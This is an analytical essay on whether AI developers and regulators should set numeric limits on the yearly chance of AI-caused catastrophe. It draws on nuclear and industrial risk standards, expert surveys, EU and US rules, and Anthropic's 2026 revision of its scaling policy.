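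The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on its safety goals, published a version in 1983 and adopted the final goals in 1986. It compared nuclear power with coal, the main competing way to generate electricity. Under one of the final goals, the chance that a reactor accident kills someone living nearby should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in any other accident. That is roughly 1 in 2 million a year. People with no opinion about a risk of 1 in 2 million could still discuss whether 0.1% was a fair addition to the dangers they already faced.

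AI companies can't simply copy these limits. The 1983 US goals covered individuals within a mile of a plant and the wider population within 50 miles, so the people at risk mostly lived in the country whose regulator set the limit. An AI model can contribute to deaths in any country. A US regulator would have a better claim than a company to decide for Americans, but people in Brazil or Indonesia don't vote for the government it answers to.

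Nuclear limits on individual risk could also allow far more deaths if applied to AI. A yearly risk of 1 in a million is tiny for each person living near a reactor. If one AI model exposed everyone alive to the same risk, the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 8 million people has the same expected toll. At Britain's upper limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. Nuclear regulators clearly didn't intend to allow risks this large. For AI, the more relevant precedents are limits on single events that kill many people.

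### Limits on a disaster that kills 1,000 people

Regulators agree much less about limits for events that kill many people than about limits for an individual's risk of death, which many of them set at 1 in a million a year. For an event that kills 1,000 people, a Sandia National Laboratories survey of regulations, which Koessler and colleagues cite, found acceptable levels ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, with Britain and Switzerland at the two ends.

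| Regulator and activity | Yearly chance considered unacceptable | Yearly chance considered acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Commission, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The British regulator accepts a risk 1,000 times higher than one the Swiss regulator rejects. Part of this gap may come from whether a limit covers a single site or all of a country's sites together. In a country with 1,000 dangerous sites, a limit on each site has to be 1,000 times stricter than a limit on all of them together to allow the same total risk.

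The acceptable limit also depends on whether a regulator considers one large accident worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident with 10 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. The permitted likelihood falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion. A regulator who considered the two equally bad would lower the likelihood only tenfold each time, so the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 10 million.

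The gap between the two formulas widens as disasters get bigger. For a million deaths, the Dutch formula would give a limit of 1 in 1,000 trillion a year, which no AI company could ever show it had met. The gentler formula would give 1 in 10 billion. This 100,000-fold difference comes purely from a moral judgement about large disasters.

A company therefore can't look up the right number for AI, and if it tried, it could choose whichever country's number suited it. Shipping regulators used another method, which doesn't transfer well to AI either. They calculated the ratio of aviation's benefit to the deaths it causes, using airline revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own analysis of costs and benefits because possibly no other industry offers comparable benefits. But they warn that much of the value of a scientific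 advance may never appear in a company's revenue. Using revenue would also let an AI company accept more deaths as its sales grew.

But the disagreement doesn't show that numeric limits are unworkable. Britain and Switzerland each chose a limit without waiting for the other to agree. In both countries, companies know the limit and the public knows whom to hold responsible for it.

The choice of limit may also matter less for AI than the huge range suggests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, described earlier, AI that helps non-experts make influenza virus raised the median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths by 1 in 1,000, even with strong safeguards. That increase is ten times the level that the British regulator considers unacceptable for an event with a hundredth as many deaths. The comparison is rough, because the forecast covers AI in general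 and the whole world. Still, if the experts are anywhere near right, the risk is well above even the most lenient limit in the table.

### What experts and the public say

Schuett and colleagues asked their 166 experts who should set thresholds for advanced AI. The experts rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
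| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts disagreed most with letting companies decide alone. The question covered thresholds in general, including capability thresholds, so the experts were rejecting something close to what developers do now. The second statement also resembles the fallback that Koessler and colleagues suggest. But the word "alone" may explain much of the disagreement, and the experts might have objected less to a company that consulted outsiders before choosing its limit.

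The experts supported input from academics (1.43) and civil society organisations (1.28) much more strongly than input from the general public (0.66). Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to leave the estimates to specialists, but a weaker reason to let them decide which risks are worth taking. A virologist knows more than most people about how likely an epidemic is, but has no more right than anyone else to decide what likelihood is acceptable.

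The experts mildly supported choosing the acceptable level of risk by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life. They tended to agree that limits from other industries don't apply to AI (0.82), which is hard to reconcile with their support for using those limits. They more strongly supported having an upper limit on risk (1.25) and applying the "reasonably practicable" rule below it (0.90). The survey had no question about what probability is acceptable, so it supports the structure that nuclear regulators use but not any specific numbers.

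The sample is also narrow for a question about the whole world. Fewer than half of the invited experts took part, and about 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The researchers add that asking about thresholds may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable.

There is less evidence about the public. The researchers also ran an open consultation, but only 45 people responded. Twelve of them wanted experts to help set thresholds, and eight wanted public consultation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which US voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. The poll may mean voters would accept less risk than AI companies do, but people can want a slowdown for other reasons, such as worry about their jobs.

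Polling people on what yearly chance of an AI disaster they would accept might not produce meaningful answers, since few people have a settled view on the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. It might be better to bring a few hundred randomly chosen people together for several days, show them the risk estimates and the benefits, and ask them to compare AI with dangers they already know, the kind of comparison the US nuclear goals used.

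### Europe's rule: choose the level in advance

The European Union requires companies to decide what level of risk is acceptable but doesn't tell them what level to choose. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its rules, which are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. As AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains, a company that signs the Code has to define measurable, capability-based risk tiers in advance. It also has to estimate the risks themselves.

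The company then decides whether each "systemic risk", the Code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, is acceptable. It must justify its approach and leave a safety margin in case its estimates are wrong or its safeguards fail. Under the commitment quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this judgement determines whether the company goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model.

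CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but can't adjust it just before a release. The Code therefore guards against companies moving the limit after seeing the results, but it doesn't ensure that the limit was sensible to begin with. Two companies could accept risks that differ a thousandfold and both follow the procedure correctly.

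The drafters likely had several reasons for leaving the level open. The EU's AI Act requires safeguards in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks, but gives no figure for the drafters to apply. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, so a strict numeric limit might have discouraged them from signing. The drafters were appointed experts rather than elected legislators, so they would have faced the same question as the companies about their mandate to set a limit. They probably knew of the idea of a numeric limit, since Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the GovAI paper on risk thresholds, was a vice-chair of one of the working groups.

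The European Commission has more authority to press companies on this. From 2 August 2026, it can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If the Commission repeatedly rejected weak justifications, companies could learn what level of risk it would tolerate, even if it never published a numeric limit.

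### Hazard levels set by the US government

In the United States, pressure grew during 2026 for the government to set safety standards. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". They argued that technology companies can't be trusted to write their own safety rules.

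Three members of the House drafted the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

A proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), describes in more detail what such standards could look like. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a common scale of AI hazard levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

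This scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. A biosafety level specifies the equipment and procedures a laboratory needs for a given germ, but not an acceptable chance that the germ will escape. A hazard level for AI could work the same way, which would make it a capability threshold set by the government.

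This would answer much of the objection about who decides, since elected politicians would be responsible for the agencies. But the agencies would still have to judge which safeguards are strong enough for each level. Unless they wrote down the risk they were willing to accept, citizens would find that judgement as hard to challenge as a company's is now.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), a House bill, comes closer to defining acceptable risk than the other proposals. It would require developers to have enough safeguards that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Developers would still choose their own "risk thresholds", which in this bill are for judging whether a model has a dangerous capability. Government-licensed private organisations would then assess whether the largest developers had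 reduced the risk enough.

The bill's test uses probability but sets no upper limit on it. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year, and a catastrophe would kill 1,000 people. If each death is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass the test even if it were certain to cause one such catastrophe every year. British regulators consider benefits when they set an upper limit, but they generally don't let a company use those benefits to justify exceeding it later. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version contains no binding federal safety standards.

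## Can a fixed limit withstand company incentives and competition?

No matter who sets a risk limit, the company developing the model has to apply it, and that company usually earns more by releasing the model than by holding it back. This leads to two objections to numeric limits. The first is that a company may adjust its risk estimates until they fall below the limit. The second is that a company that keeps to a strict limit may fall behind less careful rivals, which could leave everyone in more danger.

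### Three small changes to an estimate

The invented company from earlier sections allows its model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose that a month before launch, its experts expect 10 attempts a year that use the model, and think the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If the safeguards stop 95% of the added successes, the added risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the limit.

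Somebody now argues that 5 attempts is more realistic than 10. A colleague thinks the model adds only 0.05 percentage points, and the filter team believes its latest fixes stop 96% of added successes instead of 95%. The new estimate is:

*5 × 0.0005 × 0.04 = 0.0001*

This equals the limit, so the launch can go ahead. Nobody has lied, and experts could reasonably hold any of the three new views. But the staff looked for reasons to lower the figures only because the first answer was inconvenient.

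NASA's Space Shuttle is the best-known case of risk estimates differing widely within one organisation. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

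The Shuttle's record could not have settled the disagreement before the accident. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, and there was a 79% chance of that even if the engineers were right. But the chance of a loss within the first 25 flights was 22% by the engineers' figure and about 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. By the time the fleet retired in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in every 68.

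Other rockets provided better evidence. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier launches, about 1 in 24, and Feynman thought mature rockets might do two to four times better than that. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. They inferred the Shuttle's reliability from the need for it to be reliable, arguing that its chance of success had to be very close to 1 because it carried a crew.

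Feynman couldn't tell whether the managers wanted to reassure the people who funded them or sincerely believed their figure. Sincere optimism can make a risk threshold as ineffective as deceit can. Still, the case partly supports stating risk in numbers, because if managers and engineers had both called the Shuttle "acceptably safe", nobody would have noticed that their views of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand.

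### Making an estimate harder to bend

Koessler and colleagues want companies to fix the limit in advance, so that they can't decide afterwards that a high estimate was fine. This alone wouldn't have helped in the invented example, because the limit never changed. The company could also record the other inputs to its risk estimate before it sees the model's test results. If it recorded 10 attempts a year in January and 5 in June, it has to explain what it learned in between.

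Outsiders who don't depend on the company could make the estimate instead. Anthropic has independence rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Its reviewers may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works at Anthropic. But the reviewers only comment on the report, and Anthropic's executives decide what to do.

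Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, also points out that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. A regulator could reduce these conflicts of interest by choosing and paying the reviewers itself.

A company could also have separate teams each estimate one step of the risk model without knowing the limit or the other teams' figures. No team could then tell how low its own number had to be. This protects against deliberate adjustment better than against shared optimism. If five teams each underestimate their step by a factor of two, the overall risk estimate will be 32 times too low. Teams working apart may also miss connections between the steps, such as when the same model is good at all of them.

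### The same pressure on capability thresholds

A company that uses capability thresholds still has reasons to distort its assessment of a model. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that reached one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. As GovAI explains in its analysis, this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached such a threshold.

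Karnofsky described enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. The opposite conclusion could have been extremely damaging to the company while, in his view, doing the public little good. He doesn't think Anthropic's decisions were unreasonable. He was defending the new policy, so he had a motive to stress the old one's faults, but companies rarely volunteer that their safety assessments were under such pressure.

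The standard for safeguards can move as well. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first switched on its stricter safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard that went with them. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its filters. Karnofsky thinks protection against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a badly drawn rule or weakening a standard it was about to miss.

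Karnofsky also argues that it is easier to answer honestly when the consequences are milder, and a later event fits this argument. By November 2026, reaching the automated-research threshold no longer meant an automatic pause. Anthropic then declared the threshold met based on a forecast, as Zinner reported, though it could have waited for clearer measurements.

A risk threshold probably gives a company more chances to skew the result than a capability threshold does, because it requires more estimates, though critics can check some of those estimates against evidence. How tempted the company is depends mostly on how the result would affect it. It would be more tempted to skew a test score that delays a launch by six months than a risk estimate that leads to an extra meeting.

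### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This was a limit on absolute risk, meaning all the risk that remains from a company's models after safeguards, regardless of how risky its rivals' models are.

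Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 because of what it calls a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused to build safeguards while others kept going, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

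Its announcement gave a fuller explanation. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others of the danger, and US politics had turned away from safety rules and towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

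| | Anthropic's commitments after February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dropped | The promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place; safeguard levels set out two steps beyond current models; security against theft by states as its own commitment (now a recommendation to the whole industry) |
| Kept | Its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse; an officer responsible for the policy; anonymous reporting by staff; a yearly outside check that it followed its own procedures |
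| Added | Risk Reports every three to six months; a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals; outside review of some reports; promises that depend on what competitors do |

The old promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

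The rewrite therefore changed Anthropic's default safeguards more than the principle that they depend partly on what rivals do. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, but it now starts from more modest ones and promises stricter ones only if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead.

### Small additions and a large total

A hypothetical example shows why the choice between absolute and marginal risk matters. Suppose up to five companies offer models that give attackers about the same help.

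| Companies offering such a model | Yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.80% |
| 4 | 0.98% |
| 5 | 1.00% |

With all five in the market, each company can truthfully say that its own model hardly matters. If it withdrew, most attackers would switch to a rival's model, and the yearly chance of an attack would fall only from 1.00% to 0.98%, so its marginal risk is 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. But together the five models have added 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance, making an attack ten times as likely. The five marginal risks add up to only 0.1 points, so if each company counts only its own marginal risk, eight-ninths of the added risk is left out.

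Now suppose every company sets a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year on its marginal risk. All five pass easily. The first company to enter the market would have failed, because on its own it added 0.7 percentage points of risk, seven times the limit. Once its rivals caught up, the same model with the same safeguards would pass.

An absolute limit gives the opposite result. If attackers spread themselves evenly, each model accounts for about 0.18 points of the added risk. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on that figure would stop all five companies, and if all five obeyed it, the added risk would disappear. But a company that obeyed alone would give up its product to reduce the total by 0.02 points. Anthropic is right that a company acting alone might achieve little, but if all five companies reason this way, they will together cause a large risk.

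Anthropic has placed some checks on its use of the argument. It promises to disclose when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If it relies on marginal risk to go ahead while the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the report.

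Anthropic defines marginal risk relative to the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. Anthropic can't avoid those risks, but a government with authority over all five companies in the example could.

### A broken promise?

Some people saw the rewrite as a broken promise. GovAI's two analysts report that many readers had thought the pause commitment was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The analysts understand why some people now trust the company's remaining commitments less. One commenter told Karnofsky that the weaker commitments had not surprised them, and that it was sadder to see him shirk responsibility for government regulation.

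The analysts' first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a company would get much less attention by admitting to high risk in a report and then justifying going ahead. Other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might also use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

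GovAI's analysts became more positive after a closer look, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. If the company had kept its promise and paused, it would, by its own account, have lost its place at the frontier. If it had kept the promise but used the escape clause when the time came, it would have been tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The third option was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. The analysts preferred this option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

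Karnofsky answers the charge of bad faith by noting that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had specifically said it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that the company, himself included, let people believe otherwise. He also denies that it can rewrite its promises whenever it likes, since this change took a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025. His account of the policy's text is fair, but in giving it he concedes the critics' main point, that a promise a company can withdraw once it becomes too burdensome gives little protection in the situations that matter most.

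His practical argument is stronger. He expects that a company that paused alone while the evidence of danger was unclear would look deluded and alarmist, and that its rivals would raise money and recruit staff more easily. He thinks a call to end the race is more believable from a company that is winning it. He also preferred to change the policy early and on principle, because abandoning it just as it began to hurt would have taught other companies that such commitments are disposable.

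He doesn't rule out that a pause by one company could someday be justified, but he can't write down the conditions in advance because they depend on the politics and evidence of the time.

GovAI's analysts made two suggestions that apply even if Anthropic is right that only regulation can solve the collective action problem. In that case, they argued, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for regulation. They also suggested that it could have made more commitments that would burden it little, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals.

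### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy now includes three commitments tied to its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
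| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies if rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

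Karnofsky expects these commitments to have limited effect. He sees them more as a statement of intent than as a solution, partly because a company can't easily find out how good its rivals' safeguards are. He also rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which all sides would be better off if everyone held back, but each gains by going ahead. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If they would also rather keep racing than have everyone slow down, even a sincere offer to slow down together won't persuade them.

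OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework had a comparable clause, which allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if it could confirm that another developer had released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. The second condition tests marginal risk, and each of the five companies in the invented example could meet it. The third prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but still allows it to lower its standard in response to the least careful company. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

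Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore said, in different ways, that their own strictness can be affected by what their rivals do.

AI developers have also pointed to governments for an answer. In June 2026, Dawn reported Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that a lasting slowdown needs. In a report that month, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI wrote that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules.

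### Slowing down by choice

By early December 2026 Anthropic had not revised its written policy again, but it had changed its behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

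Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He may still be right in a narrow sense, since Anthropic chose the delay and no threshold forced it. But the delay weakens the broader claim that competition makes it impractical for one company to hold back. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's rise proves little, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any slowdown would be ruinous.

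Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough measure of how far competition limits what Anthropic will do alone.

Anthropic prefers to address competition through a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy.

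Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad tradeoff. He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence as well as a race on safety, and that even its own safety standards are badly inadequate.

Anthropic has met at least one public goal that carried no penalty for failure. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, almost three months early. But the company judged the result itself, and the goal never required it to hold back a product, so this is weak evidence about whether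 it would meet a more expensive goal.

### Would a number have made any difference?

The promise that Anthropic gave up relied on capability thresholds and the word "acceptable" rather than a number, and it still became too hard to keep. Karnofsky thought that meeting the higher security standards in time could have required Anthropic to pause development, potentially for years. The company kept the safeguards it could manage. It might also have kept a numeric limit that was easy to meet, but it would probably have abandoned one that required a pause of several years.

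Competition does make a risk threshold harder to use in one respect. A model's abilities stay the same when a rival releases something similar, but its marginal risk can fall sharply, as it did for the first company in the example. A company with a risk threshold would therefore have to say whether the limit covers every attack that uses its model or only those that wouldn't have happened without it.

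A law that applied the same limit to every developer would largely remove the competitive objection, at least within one country. Amodei has proposed such a law, still based on capability thresholds. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his call for blocking models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. This rule would bind Anthropic's US rivals equally, so fear of falling behind them can't be why it doesn't specify a probability.

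Anthropic could also name a figure without promising to meet it alone. Its policy already has a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following by itself. Anthropic could add to this column the yearly chance of catastrophe that it thinks all developers together should stay below. Doing so wouldn't bind the company or slow it down against its rivals, so competition doesn't explain why the column currently has no such figure. Possible explanations include doubts about the estimates, worries about lawsuits and reluctance to choose a figure on the public's behalf.
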